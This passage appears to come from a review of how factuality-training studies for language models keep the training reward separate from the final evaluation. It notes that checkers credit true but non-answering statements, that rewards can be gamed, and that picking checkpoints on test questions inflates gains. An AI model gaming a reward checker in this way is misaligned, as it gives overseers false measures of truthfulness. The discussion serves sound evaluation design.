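The first study separates the training reward from the evaluation most convincingly, because it changed both the model and the rule. Meta used different models, but both checkers give credit for true statements that don't answer the question, so it needed the separate helpfulness comparison to notice that problem. Goyal's study used the same program to calculate the reward and measure the result. Goyal also picked the best stage of training using the 40 test questions, which probably makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is.

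*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses different evidence for the reward and the final test. The reward relies on checklists prepared in advance and a model that estimates truthfulness, while only the test involves searching for outside documents. *MARCH* (2026) hides the answer from the checker, because a checker given the answer tends to confirm it. This should make the reward harder to game, but the developer would still need another checker for the test.

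Developers should also not use the held-back checker to choose between rewards or decide when to stop training. Each such choice favors models that score well on the checker, even if no model trains on its verdicts. A developer that keeps releasing new versions will therefore need new test questions from time to time.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check the model's long answers, though people could provide the most independent check. They call the cost prohibitive and cite an estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 250 answers from before training and 250 from after would cost $2,000, which seems modest for a project that used 40 high-end processors to train the model and 32 more to run the checker.
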